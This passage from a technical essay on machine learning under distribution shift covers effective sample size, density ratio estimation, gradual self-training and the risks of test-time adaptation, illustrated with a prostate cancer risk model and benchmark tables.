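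### When the labelled cases run out

With a long enough window, the owner knows the current mix of patients but still has no outcomes for them. The outcomes must come from the source data, which may contain few similar patients. The effective sample size measures this shortage.

Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, show that in a large sample the effective share of the source cases approaches 1/E_source[w²]. For a normally distributed feature, the average of w² is the factor e^(μ²) by which weighting shrinks the calibration set for prediction sets, and it is easy to derive. Let x be the distance from the source average in standard deviations, and let the target average be μ, with the same spread. The density ratio is then w(x) = exp(μx − μ²/2), so

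E_source[w²] = exp(−μ²) E_source[exp(2μx)] = exp(−μ²) exp(2μ²) = exp(μ²).

Chan and colleagues' toy problem fits this case. They drew 50 labelled points from N(7, 4) and 50 unlabelled points from N(11, 4). If the 4 is the variance, as is usual, the means are two standard deviations apart. The effective sample size after reweighting is then 50/e⁴, or about 0.9, so the 50 labelled points are worth less than one point from the target.

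Now suppose that new inputs arrive centred on 15. They lie four standard deviations from the source, and the effective sample size falls to 50/e¹⁶, or about 0.000006. Half of the new inputs are above 15, where a source sample would need about 32,000 points to contain one on average. A million unlabelled inputs around 15 would fix the density ratio very precisely and leave this number unchanged. (If Chan and colleagues meant 4 as the standard deviation, the effective sample sizes would be 18 for the original target and 0.9 after the move to 15.)

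| Distance between averages, in standard deviations | Effective cases out of 50 | Effective cases out of 240,486 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 39 | 187,000 |
| 1 | 18 | 88,000 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 4,400 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 30 |
| 4 | 0.000006 | 0.03 |

The last column uses the size of the American registry, which has 4,800 times as many cases as the toy problem. Even so, its effective sample size falls to one at a shift only about one and a half standard deviations larger. Collecting more source data of the same kind is therefore a poor remedy for a large shift.

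Small shifts in several features also add up. If ten independent features each move by half a standard deviation, the effective share is 8%. Maia Polo and Vicente trained decision trees on a million cases, using the exact density ratio. The outcome depended on only one feature, yet the error rose as they added irrelevant features that had also shifted.

Maia Polo and Vicente also padded most of ten real datasets with random noise to 32 features, then shifted all ten until the effective share was below 1%. Trees that used only informative features and estimated weights often beat trees that used every feature and the exact weights, so the problem was mainly the shortage of effective cases rather than errors in the weights. The design made this result more likely, because feature selection could remove the added noise and because they kept only the 75 of 7,200 simulations in which the shift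 hurt most. Dropping features can also break the covariate shift assumption, as with Pournaderi's summaries.

The effective sample size measures what the data show without relying on the model's form. An owner who knew that the true relation was a straight line could extrapolate. By Ge and colleagues' formula, the expected error of a fitted line is three times as large at a shift of two standard deviations as with no shift, and nine times as large at four, which is far less than a factor of nine million. But the curve in the toy problem contains a sine wave, and a flexible network cannot learn from 50 points around 7 whether the wave continues to 15.

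At that distance, a model has no basis for a confident prediction. Transductive dropout is designed to give high uncertainty in such cases, and refitting it on unlabelled inputs around 15 might correct its intervals there but would not make its estimate of the curve more accurate. A single label at 15 would fix the curve there to within about 0.1, the standard deviation of the noise in the toy labels. Each outcome carries less information in prostate cancer, where estimating a 12% risk of death to within three percentage points takes the outcomes of about 120 similar men.

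### Density ratios with no upper limit

In the toy problem, w(x) grows without limit as x increases, so Accous's guarantee, which requires a finite maximum, does not cover it. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this thin overlap from cases where the source never produces some of the target inputs. Under thin overlap, the ratio exists and the owner can estimate it, but often slowly.

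*Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* gives a method for such ratios. It compares the target with a mixture of source and target inputs, in which the target has share α. The relative ratio

r(x) = w(x) / [αw(x) + 1 − α]

can never exceed 1/α, which makes it easier to estimate. The method estimates r, caps it and converts it back into w. The cap loosens as data accumulate. The conversion magnifies errors where the target is common and the source rare. With α = 0.5, an r of 1.8 corresponds to a w of 9, but an r of 1.9 corresponds to 19.

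The theory also limits how heavy the ratio's tail can be. With n unlabelled inputs, the guaranteed error shrinks as n^(−(s/(2s + 1))(1 − 4/k)), where s ≥ ½ measures how smooth r is and k is the order of a finite moment, E_source[w^k]. The bound is therefore useful only if some moment above the fourth is finite. All moments are finite in the toy problem, but the bound is multiplied by the square root of the eighth moment, which is e⁵⁶. The estimate will converge eventually, but the theorem gives no reason to expect good results from 50 points.

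The number of unlabelled inputs has to grow faster than the number of labelled cases. In theory, matching the learning rate possible with a known ratio, however smooth the outcome curve, requires n^(1 + 1/(2s)) unlabelled inputs from each population for n labelled cases. Ignoring constants, 1,000 labelled cases require a million inputs if s is ½ and about 32,000 if s is 1. The 10,086 British records would be enough for about 100 of the 240,486 labelled cases if s is ½, and about 470 if s is 1. Fewer inputs may still help, since this requirement is for the best rate, but it suggests that the size of the target sample can be the limiting factor even when labelled data are plentiful.

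*Deep Regression for Repeated Measurements under Covariate Shift* (2026) extends the theory to neural networks and allows the density ratio to be unbounded, provided it has a finite moment of order slightly above two. It still assumes that the source covers every kind of input in the target.

### When the source does not cover the target

Without such coverage, the covariate shift assumption helps little. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, illustrate the problem with one feature between 0 and 1 and a classifier that predicts "yes" below some cut-off and "no" above it. Suppose the source inputs are spread evenly, the outcome is "yes" except between 0.85 and 0.95, and all the target inputs lie above 0.95. A cut-off of 0.85 makes the fewest source errors but misclassifies every target input. Importance weighting moves the cut-off to 1, which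 classifies them all correctly.

If the target outcomes above 0.95 were all "no" instead, weighting would turn a perfect classifier into one that is always wrong. The owner would see the same labelled source data and the same unlabelled inputs in both cases. The second case as described is a concept shift, but the proof then places the source and target inputs above 0.95 on alternating points of a fine grid. No input occurs in both populations, so both cases satisfy covariate shift. Ben-David and colleagues show that for any method and any amount of labelled source data and unlabelled target data, there is an outcome rule for which the method has an error rate of at least 50% with a probability of at least one half, even though one cut-off would do well on both populations.

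The construction is extreme, because the outcome can flip between neighbouring points. A man's risk at 71 is close to his risk at 70, and this smoothness lets a source case inform predictions for similar patients. It can also limit the possible risks just outside the source. Suppose the source has no men under 50, the risk of death at 50 is 4%, and doctors are confident that it changes by no more than 0.3 percentage points per year of age. The risk at 45 must then lie between 2.5% and 5.5%, and more unlabelled data on men of 45 would not narrow that range. Chen and colleagues describe such bounds as all that the data can support without overlap.

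*On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner) shows that, in some settings, unlabelled target inputs can replace labels if the assumptions connect the two populations. The total number of cases needed still grows without limit with the number of possible inputs, even under strong assumptions, but most of them can be unlabelled. The labelled sample can then be as small as in ordinary learning.

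Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, calculate the lowest average error achievable with unlimited data from both populations. They assume that each input has one correct label and that the owner can say in advance how plausible each labelling rule is. The best learner discards the rules that contradict the source data and takes a vote of the rest on each target input, weighted by plausibility. If a tenth of the target inputs lie outside the source and the vote on them splits 70–30, the lowest achievable error is 0.1 × 0.3 = 3%. The owner can measure the average uncertainty of this vote on a sample of target inputs, without labels. The result depends on the accuracy of the initial plausibilities, and, as with Zhou and Levine's method, the assumption of one correct label suits cancer deaths poorly.

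### What an owner can measure

A model's owner can tell from the inputs alone whether to wait, update or look for labels. The first step is to compare the inputs in the latest window with those used at the last update. If they differ by no more than sampling error, there is not yet enough new data to act on.

The second measurement is the effective sample size of the held-out source cases under the current weights. The size needed depends on the precision required. For example, the owner needs about 300 effective cases to measure an error rate of 14% to within two percentage points. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) gives a reason to use this measure for learned ratios too, because the average squared weight limits the variance of a weighted loss.

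The effective sample size can be misleadingly high, because capping the weights, or training the ratio to keep them small, raises it without adding any overlap. The formula also never gives less than 1 on a real sample, so it would not show how hopeless the toy problem is at 15. Another common measure, the overlapping area of the two distributions, is 32% for the original toy problem, although the effective share there is only 1.8%.

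The effective sample size can also be large when the source data contain very few cases from one group of patients. Suppose 5% of British patients are under 50 and the American registry contains only ten such men. Each of the ten gets a weight of about 1,200, but the effective sample size is still about 3,900. The owner should therefore also count the source cases in each group of patients, or near each new patient.

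| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| The latest inputs differ from the old ones by no more than sampling error | Wait |
| The inputs have moved, and every group has enough effective source cases | Refresh the weights, and refit if the model is too simple |
| The inputs have moved, and some group has few or no source cases | Report high uncertainty for that group and collect outcomes for it |

Outcomes are expensive to collect, so the owner should collect them for the cases that would improve the model most. Chan and colleagues suggest that the network that sets the dropout rates could help choose these cases, but they did not test this. The network may give misleading rates for a group that was not in its training data, so the number of nearby source cases is a safer guide.

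## Whether repeated updates without labels do damage

A deployed model may go through hundreds of updates, so its owner also needs to know whether errors from one update carry over to the next. That depends on where the training labels come from.

One bad refit does not make the next one worse in Accous, weighted conformal prediction or a full refit of transductive dropout, because all three take their labels only from the recorded outcomes of source patients. New inputs change how much each source patient counts, or how uncertain the model should be about a new patient. If a refit in March uses poor weights, the refit in April starts again from the same outcomes with a fresh estimate, and the March error is gone. Accous does carry its ratio estimates from round to round, but it fits them to a tag (source or stream) that is always correct, and it drops each estimator at the end of its block.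 Reweighting can still do harm, as weights from the newest input alone did in the Accous experiments, and every refit will be wrong if the covariate shift assumption fails.

Self-training does not have this protection. It trains the next model on the current model's predictions for new inputs as if they were true labels, so mistakes carry over from one model to the next. Tent, which changes a network to make its predictions more confident, has the same weakness because it strengthens wrong predictions along with right ones.

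### Small steps and large jumps

Self-training can succeed where a single large update fails. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) studied a version called gradual self-training in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*. It begins with a classifier trained on labelled source data. The current classifier labels each new batch, and a new classifier, trained only on those labels, then labels the next batch.

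Suppose one feature separates two classes. Class A lies between −1 and 1 and class B between 3 and 5, so the best boundary is 2, and the nearest points are 1 away from it. Both classes then move up by 0.8 at each step. After the first step, A reaches 1.8 and B starts at 3.8. The old boundary still labels every point correctly, and refitting on those labels moves the boundary to 2.8. After five such steps the boundary is at 6, midway between the classes. Without the updates in between, the boundary would still be at 2 when A lay between 3 and 5 and B between 7 and 9. It would put every point in B, and training on those labels would not help the model separate the classes.

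In this example, an input of 4 belongs to B at the start and to A at the end. This is concept shift, which reweighting cannot adapt to. Gradual self-training can, but only under the strong assumptions that the classes stay separated by a gap, each point moves less than the margin at every step, and the share of each class stays the same.

Kumar and colleagues tested gradual self-training on portraits of American high-school students, with gender as the label. They trained on 2,000 photographs from 1905 to 1935, used 14,000 unlabelled ones from 1935 to 1969 as the intermediate steps, and tested on 2,000 from 1969 to 1973. The first classifier was 98% accurate on other photographs from its own period and 75% accurate on the test period. Self-training directly on the test period raised accuracy there to 77%, and gradual self-training raised it to 84%.

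The gain depended on regularisation, which limits the size of the model's weights. An unregularised model already fits all the labels it generates, so retraining on them need not change it. Without regularisation, accuracy fell back to 77% on the portraits, and from 88% to 46% on handwritten digits that gradually rotated. More unlabelled data did not close the gap.

Gradual self-training also failed when Kumar and colleagues mixed in a growing share of images from the target period, because those images were far from any earlier ones however slowly their share grew. A British clinic that sees slightly older men each year is shifting gradually in the way the method needs, but one that sees slightly more men under 50 each year may not be. Reweighting is better suited to a changing mixture, provided the source data include some men under 50.

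### How fast the error can grow

The guarantee from Kumar and colleagues is much weaker than these results. They measure a loss between 0 and 1 that is at least as large as the error rate. If each point moves by at most ρ in a step and the model keeps a margin of 1/R, one step can multiply the loss by

β = 2 / (1 − ρR),

and add terms for the limited sample and for the best loss that any such classifier could reach. After T steps, the bound is β^(T+1) times the starting loss, plus a sampling term that grows at the same rate. When points move by half the margin, β is 4. A starting loss of 1% then gives a bound of 64% after two steps, and the bound says nothing after three. Even for tiny movements β is 2, and the bound says nothing after six steps.

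In the worst case, repeated updates without labels can make the loss grow exponentially. Kumar and colleagues construct a sequence of populations in which a loss of α becomes at least ½ · 2^T · α after 2T steps, up to a ceiling of one half, even with unlimited unlabelled data. A model that starts with a loss of 1% can reach 50% in 14 steps. But the loss stays at zero if the first classifier makes no mistakes, the classes remain separable and the unlabelled data are unlimited. When the inputs of each class follow a round bell curve and the first classifier is nearly the best possible, updating on unlimited unlabelled data leads to the best classifier for the target. So the damage depends on how wrong the first model is and how well separated the classes are.

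Self-training works badly for prostate cancer because men with identical records have different outcomes. If a model gives each of 1,000 men a 12% risk of death, self-training would label them all as survivors, since survival is the more likely outcome for each, and the next model would put their risk near zero. Training on the probabilities instead of these labels would avoid this, but the model already fits its own probabilities perfectly, so the update would change nothing.

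### Why there is a best number of steps

Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, replace the exponential bound with a much smaller one. Let ε₀ be the source error, n the number of unlabelled inputs per step, and Δ the average distance between one population and the next, measured by how far the cases have to move to turn one into the other. The error after T steps is then at most

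ε₀ + O(TΔ + T/√n) + Õ(1/√(nT)),

where O hides constants and Õ hides constants and logarithms. The proof assumes that the model's output and the loss change smoothly with their inputs. The first term in the brackets, TΔ, is the length of the whole path from source to target. The second is the error that the method picks up by fitting each new model to a finite sample with imperfect labels, which happens T times. The last term shrinks as T grows, because the method has seen more inputs in total. He, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Gradual Domain Adaptation*, describe the trade-off in the same way: errors from made-up labels build up in proportion to T, while the effective sample grows to about nT.

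Two terms rise with T and one falls, so some value of T is best. If L is the distance from source to target and Δ_max the largest average step the owner will allow, Wang, Li and Zhao put it at

T* = max{ L/Δ_max, Õ((1/(1 + Δ_max√n))^(2/3)) }.

Ignoring hidden factors, the second quantity is never more than 1, so the formula mostly favours covering the distance in as few steps as the allowed step size permits. With L = 1 and Δ_max = 0.2, that is five steps. Using fewer would make some steps too large, and by Kumar and colleagues' argument a step larger than the margin can spoil the labels. Using more adds error with little benefit. With 2,500 inputs per step and all constants set to 1, going from five steps to fifty raises T/√n from 0.10 to 1.00 and lowers the last term only from 0.009 to 0.003.

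Those fifty steps also use ten times as much data. An owner with a fixed stream of N inputs has only N/T inputs for each step. The middle term then becomes T^(3/2)/√N, while the last stays at 1/√N however the owner divides the stream. The only remaining reason to update more than once is to keep each step small. If the owner updates after every input, the bound is N, which is useless as a limit on an error rate. The bound therefore doesn't support self-training on one patient at a time, although it doesn't prove that this method would fail.

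The hidden factors can be large for deep networks, so the theory shows why a best number of steps exists but doesn't give its value. Wang, Li and Zhao looked for that number on four datasets: rotated digits, digits with shifted pixel values, portraits, and forest plots ordered by their distance from water. With source and target fixed, the error first fell and then rose as they added steps, for each sample size they tried. *Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2026) describes a method that generates artificial populations between source and target. Accuracy improved as the method used more of them and then levelled off, with no reported decline. The error may therefore start to rise later when a method can generate unlimited intermediate inputs.

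### When test-time adaptation helps and when it hurts

Gradual self-training fits a new model to each batch. Test-time adaptation makes smaller but far more frequent changes, and most of the recent evidence of damage comes from it.

Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, compared three methods on CIFAR-10 photographs with 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. Each of the 75 conditions had 10,000 images, and each method started every condition with a fresh copy of the same network. One method only recomputed the normalisation statistics from each batch of 200 images. The other two were Tent and EATA, which updates like Tent but skips uncertain and repetitive inputs and penalises large changes to important parameters.

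Averaged over all conditions, updating the statistics alone raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points, Tent by 13.3 and EATA by 12.3. As in Tent's original tests on CIFAR-10, most of the gain came from updating the statistics, which does not involve learning from the model's own predictions. The gains were largest where the unadapted network was least accurate. Tent raised accuracy from 56.5% to 81.4% at the highest severity and from 86.9% to 90.9% at the lowest.

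Each method did worse than the unadapted network in six or seven of the 75 conditions. These were mild changes in brightness, fog, contrast and blur, on which the unadapted network was already at least 90% accurate. The drops in accuracy were small. On slightly brightened images, Tent lowered accuracy by 1.1 points and updating the statistics alone lowered it by 0.8. Adapting a model that still works well is therefore unlikely to help much and may make it slightly worse.

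EATA's accuracy differed from that of the statistics alone by only 0.09 points on average, so its filter had made the learning step nearly inactive. The threshold is probably the reason, because the filter discarded any input whose predicted probabilities had a cosine similarity above 0.05 with the running average. If that average is spread evenly over ten classes, a fully confident prediction has a similarity of 0.32 and would be discarded. This result comes from one setting of one reimplementation, so it does not show that filters generally prevent learning.

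Guha Majumdar and Saha also ran each method through 256 batches without restarting it, using six corruptions in turn, and saw no collapse. Tent's accuracy even rose from 74.4% to 76.4% when the same noise came up a second time. In a much longer test, reported in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) ran Tent through all 15 corruptions twenty times, or about 47,000 batches of 64 images. The unadapted accuracy was again 56.5%, but Tent averaged only 20.1%. The two tests differed in batch size as well as length, but 256 batches are clearly too few to show that a method is stable.

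A single batch can also do damage if it has the wrong mixture of classes. Zhang, Li and colleagues measured how much an update hurts even when nothing accumulates. Their controller, PORTAL, uses a few true labels to choose between updating the model and leaving it alone. On PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, always using one alternative prediction rule lost 5.8 points against the unchanged model. Using it only when it made fewer mistakes on three labelled images per batch gained 2.3 points. On VLCS, another collection drawn from several sources, this selection reduced the loss from 11.3 points to 0.4.

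Selection also gives up some of the benefit when an update is reliably good. On 750,000 corrupted ImageNet photographs, always using the update gained 1.4 points, while selection gained 0.6. The labels must also represent the batch. If the owner picks a biased sample, adding more labels can increase the controller's confidence in the wrong choice. These results suggest how much a clinic loses when it must decide whether to use an update without outcome data.

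### How collapse happens

In a collapse, the model assigns almost every input to a few classes and does worse than it would have without adaptation. Kang and Guo (2026), in *CAMA*, give a short proof of how this can happen in models that match images to text. Corruption makes the model's representations of different images more alike, which tilts all the predictions towards the same class. Suppose that every input in a batch has the same top class. The entropy H of a prediction is the average of −log p_k over the classes, weighted by their probabilities p_k, and the top class has the smallest −log p_k. The top class therefore has a probability of at least e^(−H) for each input, and its average probability over the batch is at least e^(−average H).

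Lowering the entropy then raises the top class's share of the probability. At an average entropy of 0.1, that share is at least 90% on average, and at 0.01 it is at least 99%. Even if the original bias is small, updates that reward confidence keep pushing the model in its direction.

The prostate model would meet the condition from the start, since it ranks survival as the more likely outcome for any man whose risk of death is below 50%. If every man has a predicted risk of 12%, the average entropy is 0.37. An update that lowered the average entropy to 0.05 would reduce the average predicted risk to 5% or less, although no patient's outlook had changed.

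Kang and Guo's remedy rewards predictions that are individually confident but varied across the batch, and it keeps the average prediction close to a reference estimated from the first few batches. It prevented every collapse they observed and was the most accurate method in 20 of 21 combinations of model and benchmark, but most of these tests restarted the model for each corruption. The reference also roughly fixes how common each class should be, which would be a problem for a clinic whose patients were becoming sicker.

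### One input at a time

Small batches make collapse more likely, and patients arrive one at a time. In *The Batch Size Can Be One*, Hwang, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested seven methods that update after every image, including their own, OriTTA. Their ImageNet networks do not normalise across a batch, which makes a batch of one possible. On photographs covered in artificial fog, they ran each method 100 times from the same network, with the images in a different random order each time, and counted a run as collapsed if its accuracy fell below 5%. They also ran each method through all 15 corruptions in sequence without restarting it, and averaged the results over ten runs.

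| Method | Accuracy on fog | Fog runs that collapsed | Accuracy over 15 corruptions in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 1.5% | 100% | 1.3% |
| DeYO | 21.0% | 66% | 12.5% |
| SaTeen | 23.6% | 62% | 10.8% |
| ReCAP | 39.2% | 33% | 13.9% |
| SAR | 33.2% | 0% | 12.7% |
| EATA | 46.2% | 0% | 27.3% |
| OriTTA | 59.0% | 0% | 40.8% |

DeYO, SaTeen and ReCAP, recent methods that minimise entropy, often did well when they did not collapse. ReCAP's accuracy on fog had a standard deviation of 25 points, so hardly any single run came close to its average of 39.2%. An owner has only one stream and cannot average over 100 orderings. When the network was reset for each corruption, the best of the other methods beat OriTTA by two or three points on the three noise corruptions that come first in the sequence, so a short trial could have favoured a less stable method.

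Before any new images arrive, OriTTA uses the source model's frozen last layer to calculate a target position for each class. It then learns only from images that land near the target for their predicted class. Because it still relies on its own predictions, it also keeps one recent image per class and regularly reclassifies them. If it assigns more than a quarter of them to a single class, it restores the original weights. It never did this on fog, but did so about five times per run in the sequence of 15 corruptions.

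The type of network matters as much as the method. On a vision transformer, which normalises each image separately, most of the same methods stayed near 60% through the whole sequence, and OriTTA's lead shrank to about a point. CoTTA, a method designed for continually changing streams, did no better than guessing on every network at a batch size of one. Hwang and colleagues tested only artificial corruptions, so nobody knows how OriTTA behaves under natural shifts.

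### Resetting

The crudest remedy is to restore the source weights at regular intervals. *RDumb* (2023) proposed this as a baseline, and it has been hard to beat. Its weakness is that a reset can come too early, discarding useful adaptation, or too late, after the model has collapsed.

*When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) proposes ASR, a method that resets parts of a model only when it seems about to collapse. ASR measures how concentrated the average prediction of each batch is and compares this with a running average. When the concentration is above the running average, ASR resets the layers nearest the output, and the larger the excess, the more layers it resets. It then pulls the parameters that mattered most back towards their values from earlier adaptation. The table gives accuracy on long streams of ImageNet photographs in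 which one corruption slowly fades into another.

| Method | Easy stream | Medium stream | Hard stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 33.9% | 16.9% | 1.3% |
| ETA (filter only) | 43.2% | 19.0% | 0.3% |
| EATA (filter and penalty for moving away) | 49.5% | 39.2% | 0.8% |
| ETA with resets at fixed intervals | 49.5% | 39.4% | 9.8% |
| ETA with ASR | 51.2% | 41.9% | 17.1% |
| ROID (averages in the source weights) | 49.9% | 40.5% | 12.5% |
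| ROID with resets at fixed intervals | 49.7% | 40.1% | 15.4% |
| ROID with ASR | 51.4% | 42.8% | 22.2% |

On the easy and medium streams, any reasonable safeguard gave most of the benefit, and fixed resets slightly hurt ROID, which already had a safeguard. The timing of resets made a large difference only on the hard stream. Lim and colleagues chose ASR's settings on a small part of a hard stream, presumably using labels, so a model owner without labels might get worse results. They also found that unnecessary resets did no harm in one test, and that resetting more readily improved accuracy.

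Hwang and colleagues found a similar advantage for well-timed resets. SAR's own recovery rule restores the weights saved at the start of the current corruption. Those weights had already deteriorated by then, and SAR reset about 9,000 times per run without recovering. When OriTTA's memory check replaced that rule and resets restored the original source weights, SAR reset three times per run and its accuracy rose from 21.6% to 38.5%. EATA with fixed resets reached 28.6%.

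### Filtering and anchoring

A filter limits the damage by restricting updates to inputs with confident predictions, but it lets confident mistakes through. In the table above, ETA, which uses only the filter, failed on the hard stream. EATA, which adds a penalty for moving away from the source parameters, did twice as well as ETA on the medium stream but also collapsed on the hard one. Most of the protection in EATA therefore seems to come from the penalty, which is a form of anchoring.

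Many methods anchor the model with a teacher, a second copy of the network that supplies the training targets. The copy that learns from those targets is the student. Usually the teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's, and each step keeps 99.9% of the old teacher. The source model's share of the teacher is then 0.999^n after n steps, which is 37% after 1,000 steps and less than 1% after 5,000. By then the teacher is almost entirely an average of past student weights, so the student is learning from its own past mistakes. Sójka and colleagues therefore froze the teacher at the source weights. The student does not just copy the frozen teacher, because the two receive differently altered versions of each image.

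The next table compares the remedies on that study's long streams, with batches of 64. The first two columns are for streams that repeat the standard sequence of corruptions twenty times, and the third is for a stream without repeats. The average also includes two collections of drawings, paintings and other natural shifts.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 20 passes | ImageNet, 20 passes | Long stream without repeats | Average of five streams |
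|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 56.5% | 18.0% | 16.8% | 36.4% |
| Normalisation statistics only | 79.1% | 31.4% | 27.3% | 46.4% |
| Tent | 20.1% | 11.1% | 1.2% | 17.4% |
| EATA | 61.6% | 43.3% | 36.3% | 50.5% |
| RDumb (filter and fixed resets) | 81.1% | 41.7% | 37.0% | 53.3% |
| AdaContrast, moving teacher | 81.8% | 18.8% | 2.4% | 38.2% |
| AdaContrast, frozen teacher | 85.4% | 40.4% | 23.6% | 50.4% |
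| CoTTA, moving teacher | 56.0% | 52.8% | 8.3% | 42.7% |
| CoTTA, frozen teacher | 68.3% | 35.4% | 26.3% | 45.1% |

RDumb had the best average three years after its publication. Recomputing only the statistics beat both teacher methods in their original form, and it cannot compound errors because each batch starts afresh. Across four teacher methods, five streams and two batch sizes, accuracy was at least one percentage point below the unadapted model's in 21 of 40 cases with a moving teacher and in three of 40 with a frozen one. Those three cases all used batches of ten.

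Freezing the teacher also prevented some useful learning. It lowered CoTTA's accuracy by 17 points on the repeated ImageNet stream, where CoTTA with a moving teacher had been the best method. But with every pass, that version misclassified more of the images that the source model got right. In a related test, a teacher that moved ten times more slowly than usual was ahead of the frozen one after 20 passes but far behind after 100. Someone who tuned the teacher's speed on a short stream would therefore have chosen the wrong speed for a long deployment.

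Of the three remedies, resetting would transfer most easily to the prostate clinic, because it restores a model that somebody has validated. A frozen teacher requires altered versions of each input that keep the same label. Blurring a photograph does this, but a PSA result has no obvious equivalent. Collapse detectors look for predictions concentrated on a few classes, which is normal for this disease. Fewer than 2% of the Swedish men died of it within nine years, so a correct model would predict survival for almost everyone. If the average predicted risk began to fall, the detector could not distinguish a collapsing model from a clinic seeing healthier men.
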